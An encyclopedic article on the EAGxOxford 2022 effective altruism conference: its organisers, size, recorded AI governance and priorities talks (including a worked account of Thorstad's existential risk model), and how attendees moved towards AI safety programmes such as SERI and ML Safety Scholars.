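# EAGxOxford 2022 and its role in AI safety recruitment

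## What the conference was and who ran it

EAGxOxford 2022 was a weekend conference for students and young professionals interested in effective altruism. It took place at the Examination Schools in Oxford on 26 and 27 March. Volunteers and local organisers ran it with funding and help from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The conference covered much more than AI, but people curious about AI safety could meet others already trying to work on it.

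Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. EA Oxford, a student group, describes it similarly on its Oxford SU page and says the aim is to tackle "the world's most pressing problems". These have included global poverty, the treatment of farmed animals, pandemics and advanced AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports people in the movement. It runs conferences, helps local and university groups, and operates the EA Forum, the discussion site where attendees and staff wrote most of what is on record about EAGxOxford.

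AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It includes technical alignment, which is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and AI governance, which is work on the policies, institutions and norms that shape how AI is built and used. Many people in EA care about the field because they think advanced AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

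### EA Global and EAGx

CEA runs its own international conferences, called EA Global. Its staff choose the content, decide whom to admit and produce the event. At EAGx conferences, which CEA has supported since 2016, local organisers do all of this. The "x" comes from TEDx, the community-run version of the TED talks.

The stated audiences also differ. According to the standard questions and answers on the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EAGxOxford 2022* page, EA Global is mostly for people who have a solid grasp of EA ideas and are already taking significant action on them, many of them in paid work. An EAGx is for people who know the core ideas, want to learn what to do about them, and live in or come from the region. This is CEA's later standard wording, but the division is an old one. Around 2019, CEA used a funnel to explain that the typical EAGx attendee was a "follower" and that the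 conference was meant to help turn followers into "participants" or "contributors". This is about as close as CEA comes to describing an EAGx as a recruitment event, and the recruitment is into EA as a whole rather than AI safety in particular.

*CEA's Community Events Programme* (OllieRodriguez, 2022) lists what CEA gave local organisers of community events that year: flexible funding, high-level advice, pay for their time, and free use of the software behind CEA's own conferences, including Zoho for applications and Swapcard for arranging meetings between attendees. The amount of advice depended on the size of the event and its organisers' experience. For small retreats, CEA often acted more like a grantmaker than an adviser.

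The local team picks the speakers at an EAGx, so the balance of subjects can depend heavily on circumstance. The organisers of EAGxCambridge, held in March 2023, described how this happened at their conference. They had wanted a broad programme with AI risk, global health and biosecurity as joint top priorities, but ended up with nine talks or workshops on AI, fifteen about the EA movement itself, and four each on animals, global health and biosecurity. One reason was that a member of the content team who worked in AI safety began specialising in AI sessions halfway through, while the content lead covered every other subject. Then time ran short, and the team sent a large batch of invitations from lists that by then leaned towards AI. CEA had not asked for an AI-heavy conference. The Oxford organisers do not seem to have left a comparable account, so it would be a mistake to read the weight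 of AI in their programme as CEA policy.

CEA gave organisers some guidance on goals. In a comment under the same retrospective, Ollie Base of CEA's events team wrote that CEA supports EAGx events primarily "to connect the community", on the theory that deep collaborations come out of people meeting. Other aims were to introduce attendees to ideas, widen newer people's social networks and seed new local hubs. The comment dates from 2023, so the Oxford team may have worked from slightly different guidance.

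### The Oxford weekend

CEA announced the conference as a weekend of "networking, workshops, talks and a career fair" that would help people "work out their path to impact". Tickets cost £40 but were free for students, and other discounts were available. Applicants who could not easily afford the trip could request help with travel on the application form. CEA has since said that its conferences cost $500 to $2,000 per person, with EAGx events towards the lower end, so a full-price ticket would have covered around a tenth of the cost per person.

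The deadline for applications was 14 March, twelve days before the conference began. Applicants used a single form for several conferences that spring and could choose any of Oxford, Boston, Prague and EA Global in London. EAGxBoston took place the weekend after Oxford. It gave priority to people from the Americas, and its organisers encouraged applicants from the UK and Europe to go to Oxford instead. They also pointed people who would need a visa for either country towards Oxford, because a US visa was much harder and more expensive to get at the time. About 30 people attended both conferences. Oxford was a regional conference, but some of its attendees had probably travelled a long way.

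Some attendees were not students. Olivia, who wrote *What I learnt from attending EAGx Oxford* (2022), worked in communications for a housing association. She had been involved in EA for about seven months and had never done anything EA-related in person. Another attendee had spent just five months running a small mental health project and found that people at the conference counted it as experience. They were only two of several hundred attendees, but they fit the audience that CEA described.

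### The organisers

The names of EAGxOxford's organising team are hard to establish because there seems to be no published list of them. There is one for EAGxBoston, which gives the five core organisers, their home cities, and the CEA staff who supported them.

Charlotte Darnell, who later joined CEA's community health team, is the one person confirmed to have worked on EAGxOxford 2022. Her CEA staff biography lists it among her community-building projects outside CEA but does not give her role.

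A second organiser was almost certainly Ollie Base. A commenter under Olivia's post introduced himself as "Ollie, one of the organisers here", thanked her for the feedback, and promised to send out more advice in future on how to get the most out of a conference. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s *Ollie Base* biography places him on the events team, though it does not mention Oxford. The Boston organisers thanked Base for his support that same spring, and a year later he gave a talk at EAGxCambridge called "How To Make The Most of EAGx", the same subject the commenter had promised advice on. This does not prove the identification, since Ollie is a common enough name in Oxford. But if it is right, at least one of the people who called themselves organisers was on CEA's staff, and the roles of local organisers and CEA were less clearly separated than the official description suggests.

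A recording of the opening session survives and runs a little under fifteen minutes. The episode listing on My Podcast Data credits it to "the organisers of EAGxOxford and William MacAskill" but does not name the organisers. MacAskill is the Oxford philosopher who helped to found both the movement and CEA.

### How many people came

Before the event, CEA said it was excited to welcome "over 400 people". In a footnote to the July 2022 update on community events, OllieRodriguez wrote that EAGxOxford and EAGxBoston had both been bigger than EA Global London 2019. *CEA's 2019 annual review* reports around 560 attendees for that conference. If "bigger" refers to attendance, which is the natural reading, EAGxOxford drew more than about 560 people, exceeding CEA's expectation.

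The Boston organisers, writing after Oxford had taken place, called their conference the largest EAGx ever. Boston received 1,283 applications, accepted 1,005 and registered 950 people, so Oxford must have been smaller than that. Nothing published narrows the range of 560 to 950 much, although the original figure of 400 makes the lower half seem more likely.

People sometimes describe EAGxOxford as "one of the largest EAGx events of 2022", but figures of some kind are available for only four of that year's nine EAGx conferences.

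| Conference | Date | Size | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGxOxford | March 2022 | more than about 560 | inference from CEA's comparison with London 2019 |
| EAGxBoston | April 2022 | 950 | registrations |
| EAGxBerlin | September 2022 | 700–1,000 | organisers' expectation beforehand |
| EAGxBerkeley | December 2022 | about 550 | organisers' estimate of attendance, from 600 registrations |

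Boston was clearly larger. Berkeley was probably a little smaller, but its estimate and Oxford's lower bound are both rough and very close, so that ranking depends mainly on Oxford having exceeded its bound by some margin. Berlin may well have been larger if the numbers in the *EAGxBERLIN* announcement held up, though Oxford's own announcement shows how inaccurate such numbers can be. The remaining conferences were in Prague, Australia, Singapore and Rotterdam, plus one online. The description is fair if it means that Oxford was among the larger conferences, but it doesn't support a claim that Oxford was the second largest. The conference was modest in size compared with EA Global that year.

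### A year of expansion

EAGxOxford was the first EAGx of 2022, a year in which EA conferences grew very quickly. All of CEA's events in 2020 had been virtual. EA Global returned to London in October 2021, with about 900 people attending in person and another 630 online, but the Omicron wave then delayed EAGxPrague from December to May 2022. By spring 2022, many people who had joined EA during the pandemic had never been to a conference. The Boston organisers estimated that in the United States alone, some 1,500 students had finished an introductory or in-depth EA course since the country's last EA conference, in 2019. This backlog helps explain why the Oxford conference outgrew its planned size of 400 people.

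At the start of 2022, CEA also widened its funding from EAGx conferences to other events that community members wanted to run. By July it had supported four EAGx conferences and six other community events that year. Most were general EA conferences or retreats. The list for the second half of the year and beyond included some more specialised events, such as an AI governance conference for students and a French summit on existential risk and safe technologies. CEA said that it particularly wanted applications for events on a single cause. A student interested specifically in AI would soon have had more specialised events than EAGxOxford to choose from.

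Growth was steepest at the EA Global conferences. *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023*, by CEA's events team, reports three EA Globals in 2022, in London, San Francisco and Washington, D.C., with roughly 1,300 to 1,500 people at each. CEA had last run three in one year in 2017, when their combined attendance was about 1,200. In its review of 2022, CEA counted four times as many attendances across its whole programme as in 2021, and called the year by far the most successful in the history of its events.

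It was successful but expensive. The same review lists cost control as the main failure of the events programme, because CEA focused on scale for most of the year and was slow to adjust as the community's finances worsened. EA lost a significant funder when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November. A commenter called Ryan objected that "a year of continued growth" was a misleading summary of 2022, which seems partly fair. For 2023, CEA cut some meals and most travel grants at EA Global. EAGxOxford took place in the more generous period just before these cuts, with free student tickets and an offer to reimburse fares.

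Oxford had also hosted an EAGx in 2016, the first year CEA supported the series, according to konrad's *Why you should consider going to EA Global* (2017). konrad had doubted whether such conferences were worthwhile but left that one convinced, having usually had to choose among three sessions running at once.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EAGxOxford 2026* page announced another conference at the Examination Schools for 25–27 September 2026, this time running from Friday afternoon to Sunday evening and giving priority to people from the UK and Ireland. The page lists AI safety first among its subjects, ahead of biosecurity, global health and animal welfare, whereas the short announcement for 2022 did not mention AI. Whether the 2026 conference went ahead as planned is unconfirmed.

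## What the programme offered on AI safety

No public copy of EAGxOxford's timetable seems to exist. Attendees at CEA's conferences find the agenda and sign up for sessions in the Swapcard app, so the Oxford schedule may have existed only there. The recordings are therefore the main evidence of how much AI safety the programme included.

At least 20 recordings from the conference are public. Nineteen are episodes of *EA Talks*, a podcast by Peter Gebauer and Patrick Brinich-Langlois that consists mostly of audio from EA conference videos. The other, by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, is among the *Public talks (GPI researchers)* of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a University of Oxford research centre that studies how to do the most good with limited resources. There may well be more recordings, since the podcast may not have carried every video from Oxford. In *2022 EA conference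 talks are now live*, Nathan and Darnell (2023) announced that talks from Oxford and six other conferences were on CEA's YouTube channel, but did not say how many there were.

The table sorts 16 of the 20 by subject, with lengths from EA Talks where it gives them.

| Subject | Recorded sessions |
|---|---|
| AI | Lennart Heim and Caroline Jeanmaire on early careers in AI governance (54 minutes); in part, Benjamin Hilton on doing good as a software engineer |
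| How to set priorities | Joshua Monrad on steering the movement; David Thorstad on existential risk; Hayden Wilkinson on findings from global priorities research |
| Global poverty | Kwamina Orleans-Pobee on cash transfers (24 minutes) |
| Animals and food | Seren Kell on sustainable proteins (23 minutes) |
| Climate change | Goodwin Gibbins, a talk and group discussion on open questions (52 minutes) |
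| Research careers | Julian Jamison on life as a researcher (24 minutes); David Janků on help with choosing a thesis topic (25 minutes) |
| Charities and operations | Karolina Sarek on starting a charity (44 minutes); a Q&A on operations careers (26 minutes) |
| The EA movement | The opening session (15 minutes); Grace Adams on spreading EA ideas (24 minutes); Charlotte Darnell and Ollie Base on running events (25 minutes); Dewi Erwan on ambition (26 minutes) |

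The subjects covered across the 20 also include biological risk and food security. (The session on running events also puts Base at the Oxford conference, which makes it more likely that Base was the organiser who signed as "Ollie".)

Many of these sessions were about kinds of work, such as research, operations, software engineering or founding a charity, so a student could attend without having settled on a cause. Even Kell's talk on proteins covered how young people could build a career in that industry. This focus on careers suited a conference that CEA advertised as a place to work out a "path to impact", and the main AI session followed the same pattern.

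### The AI sessions

Heim and Jeanmaire's session was called "Early-Career Opportunities in AI Governance". According to its description on EA Talks, Heim introduced the AI governance problem, gave an overview of the work it needs "with lots of examples", and suggested some ways to get started. So the session was for people who might want to enter the field but did not yet know what the work involved.

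Heim has a background in electrical engineering. The podcast episode *AI compute governance with Lennart Heim* introduces him as a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), though he may not yet have held that post in March 2022. He specialises in compute, the chips and computing power needed to train and run AI models. Governments can in principle monitor or restrict access to these, as the United States does with its export controls on AI chips. Governance needs engineers as well as lawyers and political scientists, and in the same interview Heim discussed which types of engineers the field needs.

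Jeanmaire had been director of strategic research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research centre that the computer scientist Stuart Russell directs. Jeanmaire also joined two CEA staff members in the Q&A on operations careers. AI safety organisations also need operations staff, who run the organisation, including its finances, hiring and events.

*Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* explains what "work on AI governance" covers more specifically than the session's description does. The team, which included Heim, planned to work out intermediate policy goals, such as having outside experts examine the most powerful models without spreading the ability to build them. It also planned to study particular policy levers, assess proposals others had made, such as more high-skilled immigration to the US and UK, and advise decision-makers directly. A student could try a small version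 of most of these tasks in an essay or dissertation.

*How could AI governance go wrong*, an edited transcript of a talk given to EA Cambridge in February 2022, a month before the Oxford conference, gives some idea of how speakers were introducing the subject to newcomers. It has sections on racing and dominance and on what people can do. The discussion on the same page also covers lethal autonomous weapons and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. One example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a computer warning of a nuclear attack, and the worry is that people will be less willing to disbelieve a machine-learning system. Heim may have chosen quite different examples, but a newcomer in early 2022 could expect the field to cover several distinct dangers.

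Hilton, who worked at the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, spoke about how software engineers can do good. Only part of the talk concerned AI, and none of the sessions in the table was devoted to alignment research. Hilton's was probably the closest to technical alignment, since alignment researchers run experiments on AI models and need people who can write the code. At EAGxBerlin that September, Sharma's session, *How could you contribute to the development of safe AGI?*, covered technical research, governance, field-building and helping other alignment workers be more productive. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) Sharma described the skills each requires and how to test one's fit for them. An Oxford attendee hoping to do technical work would have had to gather this information from conversations.

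### Whether there was a large AI safety track

The programme probably had no AI safety track, at least among the talks. One of the 20 recordings is wholly about AI and another is partly about it. AI's share is larger when measured by time, but only because of one long session. Heim and Jeanmaire's was the longest of the 12 sessions whose lengths appear in the table, and took up about 15 per cent of their combined six hours.

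Other EA conferences of the period had more on AI. EA Talks released 15 episodes from EA Global in San Francisco between early September and the end of October 2022, and four were plainly about AI: one on forming your own views on AI safety, one on rationality and alignment, one on trends in computing power and one on competition law. EAGxCambridge had nine AI sessions in March 2023. Neither comparison is exact, because the San Francisco episodes are also only some of that conference's sessions and the Cambridge figure includes unrecorded workshops.

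The recordings could be misleading. They include some participatory sessions, such as Gibbins's discussion on climate change, but small workshops and meetups are much less likely to have been filmed, so several AI safety workshops could have taken place without appearing in any list of videos. The organisers of EAGxRotterdam needed speakers' permission to release that year's talks, and if Oxford worked the same way, some speakers may have declined. There also seems to be no public list of the organisations at the career fair. Unless several missing AI sessions are found, the fairest description of EAGxOxford is a general EA conference with one substantial introduction to AI governance.

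### Talks about what to prioritise

More of the recorded talks were about how to choose between problems than about AI itself. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the Global Priorities Institute was based in Oxford. Two of its philosophers, Wilkinson and Thorstad, gave talks.

Wilkinson presented key findings from global priorities research. A similar introductory talk by Wilkinson, listed by the Global Priorities Institute, covered what such research is, why it might be valuable, and which findings could affect whether we think longtermism is true. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Many people in EA came to AI safety through longtermism, so doubting it can lead them to doubt how much AI safety matters relative to other causes.

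Monrad urged the EA movement to do more "steering", which means checking that its direction is right, relative to "rowing", which means moving faster in its present direction. Rowing includes recruiting more people to causes that EA already favours. A recruitment event that brings more students into AI safety is therefore rowing, and its value depends on whether AI safety is where those students should go.

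Erwan's talk, "Ambitiously trying to solve big problems", covered the "immense opportunities" to be ambitious, how to start, and why trying could be fun. This message was common at the time. When MacAskill opened EA Global in London later that spring, he also encouraged ambition, while covering some risks to the movement's culture. Erwan's and Monrad's advice is compatible, but a student who took only Erwan's might commit to a cause before examining the case for it, while a more cautious student might keep examining and never start. Which mistake is worse must depend partly on the student, and I would not expect a weekend of half-hour talks to settle it.

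### Thorstad's challenge

The most direct challenge to the usual case for AI safety was Thorstad's talk, "Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils", which shares its title with a working paper from the same month. The paper (Thorstad, 2022) argues that a high risk of catastrophe at best makes no difference to the value of reducing that risk, and usually lowers it, whereas people often assume that high risk makes reducing it especially valuable. In a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, Thorstad points out that this upsets the usual sides of the debate, in which people who think risk reduction is overwhelmingly important try to convince everyone else that the situation is dire.

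"Existential risk pessimism" here means the view that existential risk this century is very high, say 20 per cent. Some well-known estimates are close to this. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the risk by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by then.

The paper begins with a simple model that comes from Ord himself and from Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence is worth the same amount, v. Each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing has any value afterwards. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

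v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r.

Here is the calculation for a 10 per cent reduction (f = 0.1), with v set to 1:

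| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future before | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | 0.99/0.01 = 99 |
| This century's risk after the reduction | 0.18 | 0.009 |
| Value of the future after | 0.82/0.2 = 4.1 | 0.991/0.01 = 99.1 |
| Gain | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The pessimist reduces risk by two percentage points instead of a tenth of one. But the future the pessimist saves is worth much less, because another catastrophe will probably come in a few centuries, and the two effects cancel exactly.

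The model also limits the gain to v, the value of one more century of human existence, even if this century's risk is removed entirely. Billions of people live in a century, so that is a great deal, but it is not the astronomical value that people get by multiplying a small probability by all the lives that might ever exist. In Thorstad's example, an action that lowers this century's risk by one trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century in the model, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

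The model is arguably too crude, and Thorstad tries several changes to it. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, the same 10 per cent reduction is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20 per cent and 5v at 2 per cent. With quadratic growth the figures are 4.5v and 495v. Growth therefore makes the reduction more valuable at both levels of risk, but far more so for the optimist, who thinks the risk is low. Reducing the risk by 10 per cent in every century at once would be an extraordinary achievement, but it is worth only five-ninths of v to someone who thinks the risk is 20 per cent.

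What can rescue the pessimist is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to manage it. The risk is high now but will fall to a low level if we get through the next few centuries, so someone who helps humanity survive the dangerous period is saving a long and safe future. Thorstad calculates what the 10 per cent reduction would then be worth, assuming a risk of 20 per cent per century while the danger lasts:

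| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The top left and bottom left figures differ by a factor of a hundred only because of how safe the world becomes afterwards. A long dangerous period removes nearly all of the gain, because humanity probably won't reach the safe future even if it survives this century. So the pessimist needs the danger to be short and the later risk to be very low.

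Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect this. Pessimists usually argue that new technologies are dangerous and future ones will be more powerful, which seems to suggest that risk will rise. He considers three reasons why it might fall instead.

Thorstad finds the idea that humanity might become wiser too vague to support as large a drop in existential risk as the argument needs, and tests it with the example of political unity. Even a country with only 5 per cent of the world's population would have just 20 times as many people to protect if it joined a world government. That would strengthen its reasons to reduce the risk, but by far too little.

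Thorstad thinks the best of the arguments is probably that humanity might become richer and spend more on safety. It relies on an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people value extra consumption less as they grow wealthier and have more to lose in a catastrophe. But in that model risk comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly worry about technology, and safety technologies can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, which it hardly does at present.

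Finally, humanity might settle other planets. This would protect against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that takes control of Earth and is then "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

I think these replies are strong against the idea that safety will arrive by default, but weaker against the time of perils hypothesis itself. Estimates like Ord's are for the risk by 2100. They don't imply the same risk in every later century, and many pessimists may already have had something like a time of perils in mind. Thorstad shows how much of their case depends on it. The argument has held up well enough to get further attention. A later version, *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), appeared in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, and *The Value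 of Existential Risk Mitigation* (Muñoz Morán) extended the model to more complicated patterns of risk. The episode list in *EAG Talks* (Bergman) also includes a 57-minute talk with the same title that Thorstad gave at EAGxCambridge in 2023.

For someone deciding whether to work on AI safety, Thorstad's biggest omission is the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage existential risks. Thorstad sets this aside in a footnote because it raises questions too difficult to address in one paper. Anyone who expects AI to bring lasting safety if it goes well, and disaster if it goes badly, has a reason to think that work on AI safety now could be worth many centuries of human life. Others would need a different argument, and Thorstad allows that there may be one, since some efforts to reduce existential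 risk could be so cost-effective that the benefits to people alive today are enough to justify them.

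## How a student could move from the conference into AI safety work

A student who wanted to move from EAGxOxford into AI safety had to do most of the work alone. This meant applying to the conference, finding the right people in an app, asking them for meetings, deciding which of their suggestions to follow, and then winning a place on a course or fellowship run by another organisation.

Getting into the conference was probably the easiest step. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) encourages people who are unsure about applying to its conferences to apply anyway. Organisers also sometimes admit people with little involvement in EA if their studies or profession would make them useful to other attendees. CEA's wording dates from after the Oxford conference, but if the Oxford team took a similar view, a computer science student who knew only the basics of EA had a fair chance of admission.

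### Finding people to meet

CEA gives attendees access to Swapcard roughly one to two weeks before a conference. In their profiles, people describe what they do, what they want to talk about and what help they can offer. They can look through each other's profiles and request one-to-ones, which are prearranged meetings between two attendees that often last about half an hour. Whoever makes the request suggests a time and a meeting point.

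The attendee with the mental health project, who had never been to an EA conference, described in detail how well this could work. They filtered the attendee list for entrepreneurship and mental health, read 30 to 50 profiles over a couple of hours, and wrote to 15 people, explaining how a meeting might be useful to both sides. They expected about half to reply, but all 15 asked to meet. Over the weekend they held 20 one-to-ones and talked to 30 or 40 new people in total. They had planned to go to two or three talks or workshops but skipped them all.

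They think they succeeded partly because they wrote within a day or two of the app opening, while people still had free slots, and partly because they had something to offer. Neither may be necessary, since someone who went to EAGxBoston replied that they had also done well, despite sending most of their messages at most a couple of days ahead, mainly asking for help, and having no full-time EA project.

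This attendee spent over half of the twenty meetings mainly giving advice. They encouraged five to seven people to apply to EA Funds for pilot money and offered to review the applications. None of these meetings is known to have concerned AI, but a student interested in AI would also have needed to move from a conversation to an application. The attendee suspected that their modest experience was so useful because few people in EA worked on mental health or entrepreneurship. More people at the conference probably had some experience of AI safety, but more students probably wanted to talk to them too.

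In *What I learnt from attending EAGx Oxford*, Olivia describes filling the schedule with talks and workshops, having found out only the day before that the main aim was to have lots of one-to-ones. The few Olivia had were valuable. Olivia had come alone, without a clear direction, and would have liked a "lonely and new" meetup, since other groups, such as religious people in EA, had meetups. One of the speakers replied that they would have appreciated one too. Tom, another first-timer, also hadn't realised how much the one-to-ones mattered, but found only two or three talks relevant and so had time to arrange meetings at the last minute. Tom recommended volunteering to people who come alone, because volunteers quickly make friends with each other.

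Olivia's account does not concern AI either. Olivia left with more career direction and a connection that seemed likely to last, which met the definition of a "great outcome" that Olivia had written down beforehand. But the account shows two obstacles a student could face in moving from the conference into AI safety work. The organisers had not made it clear early enough that attendees should arrange meetings, and filtering by field is of little use to someone who doesn't yet know which field to choose. A student who was only vaguely curious about AI might have done better to go to the AI governance careers talk first and ask for meetings afterwards.

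The organisers of the 2026 conference told applicants, in their announcement on the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum, that most of the value comes from one-to-one meetings, and that people have about a dozen of these on average. They also offered three information sessions before applications closed.

### What an adviser could offer

The fullest account of conversations about AI is Akash's *Three Reflections from 101 EA Global Conversations*. Akash, who was mostly giving advice, had recently moved to Berkeley, California, where many AI safety researchers work, and went to EAGxOxford, EAGxBoston and EA Global London that spring. Akash counts 101 one-to-ones, give or take ten, the vast majority with people interested in AI safety or in longtermist community-building. More than ten of these people already gave a large part of their time to such work, but many of the people Akash met did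 not know about the research or researchers widely discussed in Berkeley.

Akash illustrates this with an invented student, Alice, who has taken several machine-learning classes and will spend the summer on a professor's project that has little to do with AI safety. Akash asks whether Alice has considered writing clearer summaries of alignment research or trying Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a research challenge about getting AI models to report information they have learned. Another option is a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to study independently and perhaps visit Berkeley. Alice has not heard of most of these options. Akash thinks it is hard to choose well without knowing them, but does not think Alice should necessarily drop the summer project. After real meetings like this, Akash often added people to group chats with others they should know.

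Akash found Oxford more valuable than Boston, mostly because fewer people in the UK already knew Akash's contacts or the ideas going around in the US. The students who met Akash presumably benefited for the same reason, but they could have got some of this help elsewhere. A commenter from 80,000 Hours said Akash's three main suggestions (meet people in the field, consider a wide range of options, and write your ideas down) were a good summary of what the organization's one-to-one advisers try to provide.

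Much of the information was also free online. *AI safety starter pack* (Hobbhahn, 2022), published the day after the conference ended, listed courses, podcasts, communities and sources of funding. Hobbhahn claimed that two or three hours of study a week would give someone a good understanding of the field within a year. But Hobbhahn's own biggest obstacles had been psychological, including a vague feeling of not being up to the task. If such obstacles are common, a half-hour conversation with someone encouraging could help even a student who has already read the list.

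### The one documented case

CEA's July 2022 update on community events, by OllieRodriguez, contains the only documented case of someone moving from EAGxOxford towards AI safety. An unnamed attendee reported making connections that helped them plan how to build their skills in the field. They applied to two summer programmes, the SERI Fellowship and ML Safety Scholars, and both accepted them. They estimated a 10 per cent chance that they would have applied to SERI without attending EAGxOxford and EA Global London, and a 60 per cent chance for ML Safety Scholars.

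If these estimates are right, the two conferences raised the chance of a SERI application by 90 percentage points and that of the other application by 40, for an expected 1.3 extra applications out of two. But whether this person would have tried to enter the field at all that summer may matter more for their career. Without the conferences, they had a 60 to 70 per cent chance of applying to at least one programme, depending on how much the two possibilities overlapped, and so a 30 to 40 per cent chance of applying to neither. That is a large effect for two weekends, but the attendee would probably have applied to an AI safety programme anyway.

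The attendee's estimate can't show how much of this was due to Oxford, because it compares attending both conferences with attending neither. Missing only Oxford might have changed nothing, if the other conference would have been enough to prompt the SERI application, or it might have caused the full 90-point drop, if the attendee needed both.

*EA conferences in 2022* (Vaintrob and Wiley, 2021) gave provisional dates of 15 to 17 April for EA Global London, and the London announcement, *EA Global* (2022), set an application deadline of 31 March. The dates for the two programmes come from their own announcements.

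| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26–27 March | EAGxOxford |
| 31 March | Applications for EA Global London closed |
| 1 April | Applications for SERI's summer research fellowship opened |
| 15–17 April | EA Global London |
| 17 April | Applications for SERI's fellowship closed |
| 4 May | ML Safety Scholars announced |
| 31 May | Applications for ML Safety Scholars closed |

Anyone who met the SERI deadline had at most a weekend to act on what they heard in London, so Oxford probably influenced that application more. Oxford may also have prompted the attendee to go to London, since they still had four days to apply for that conference. ML Safety Scholars opened after both conferences, and the dates give no reason to credit one over the other.

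OllieRodriguez warned that this was one of the best stories CEA had found and was not a typical conference experience. ML Safety Scholars rejected more than three applicants for every one it admitted. If other people applied because of something they heard in Oxford and were rejected, CEA would have had little reason to feature them.

No named person seems to have publicly credited EAGxOxford 2022 with their move into alignment or governance. Few people write publicly about why they changed careers, so the conference may well have led to some such moves, but the only evidence for now is one anonymous report.

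### The two programmes and what became of them

The "SERI Fellowship" was most likely the one described in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* (2022). It offered ten paid weeks of existential risk research in Berkeley, including technical and governance work on AI, mainly to undergraduate and graduate students. International applicants, who would have included most students coming from Oxford, could only take part remotely because the organisers could not help with visas. Students could also have applied for a similar ten-week fellowship run in person by the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (2022), which had a track for AI projects. Its deadline was 3 April, a week after EAGxOxford.

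CEA could conceivably have meant MATS, another programme from that summer, which the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) advertised. MATS paired aspiring researchers with established alignment researchers and expected applicants to have some technical research experience already. Applications closed in May, so if CEA meant MATS, the argument from the SERI deadline fails.

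ML Safety Scholars required much less experience. According to *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, it taught undergraduates enough machine learning to begin empirical safety research. Applicants needed calculus, some programming, and either linear algebra or statistics. Participants worked remotely for 30 to 40 hours a week and received $4,500 for finishing. They used public lectures from universities such as MIT and a new safety course by Dan Hendrycks. The attendee in CEA's example was therefore probably an undergraduate with some technical background. They probably could not have done both programmes in full, because their dates overlapped almost completely. CEA published its account while both were running and did not mention which one the attendee chose.

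Getting a place did not guarantee that a student would finish. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* (Woodside, 2022) reports that the programme received over 450 applications and admitted just over 100 students, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Many had assumed that the stated hours were exaggerated. Of the graduates, 44 said that the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite. Some came away less keen to do the research, which Woodside did not consider a bad result, since many students had joined to find out whether it suited them. The retrospective covers only the summer, so it cannot show how many went on to work in the field.

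Neither programme is open to an Oxford student now. On 1 November 2022, Woodside still hoped for a "next MLSS", but FTX, whose Future Fund had funded the programme, collapsed that same month. The organisers did not run MLSS again in 2023, and gave no reason in their reply to a would-be applicant. The Center for AI Safety's *Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program*, an eight-week online course for people who already knew deep learning, was a partial replacement.

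Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a $400,000 grant for the SERI fellowship at some point after March 2021, according to Good Ventures. The fellowship continued, but by 2025 it had narrowed to accept only Stanford students (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, *SERI Summer Fellowship*, 2025). The same rule applied the following summer, when the stipend was $8,000 (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, 2026).

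### A student group in the same city

Students in Oxford could also find AI safety through a technical AI safety group that students founded in January 2022, two months before the conference. The founders deliberately launched it as part of an AI group instead of an EA one. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* reports that events for people interested in AI reached a much larger technical audience than earlier outreach to people interested in EA or longtermism. The founders also found it surprisingly easy to interest people in AI safety without mentioning EA or longtermism.

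The founders held nine speaker events, which drew between 24 and 73 people each. On average, 69 per cent of attendees had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Much of the value seemed to come from the socials afterwards. Another 65 people signed up for a course on the fundamentals of AI safety, in 11 small cohorts, though the founders did not report how many finished. Students could then join "Labs", research projects that took only about an hour of an expert supervisor's time each week.

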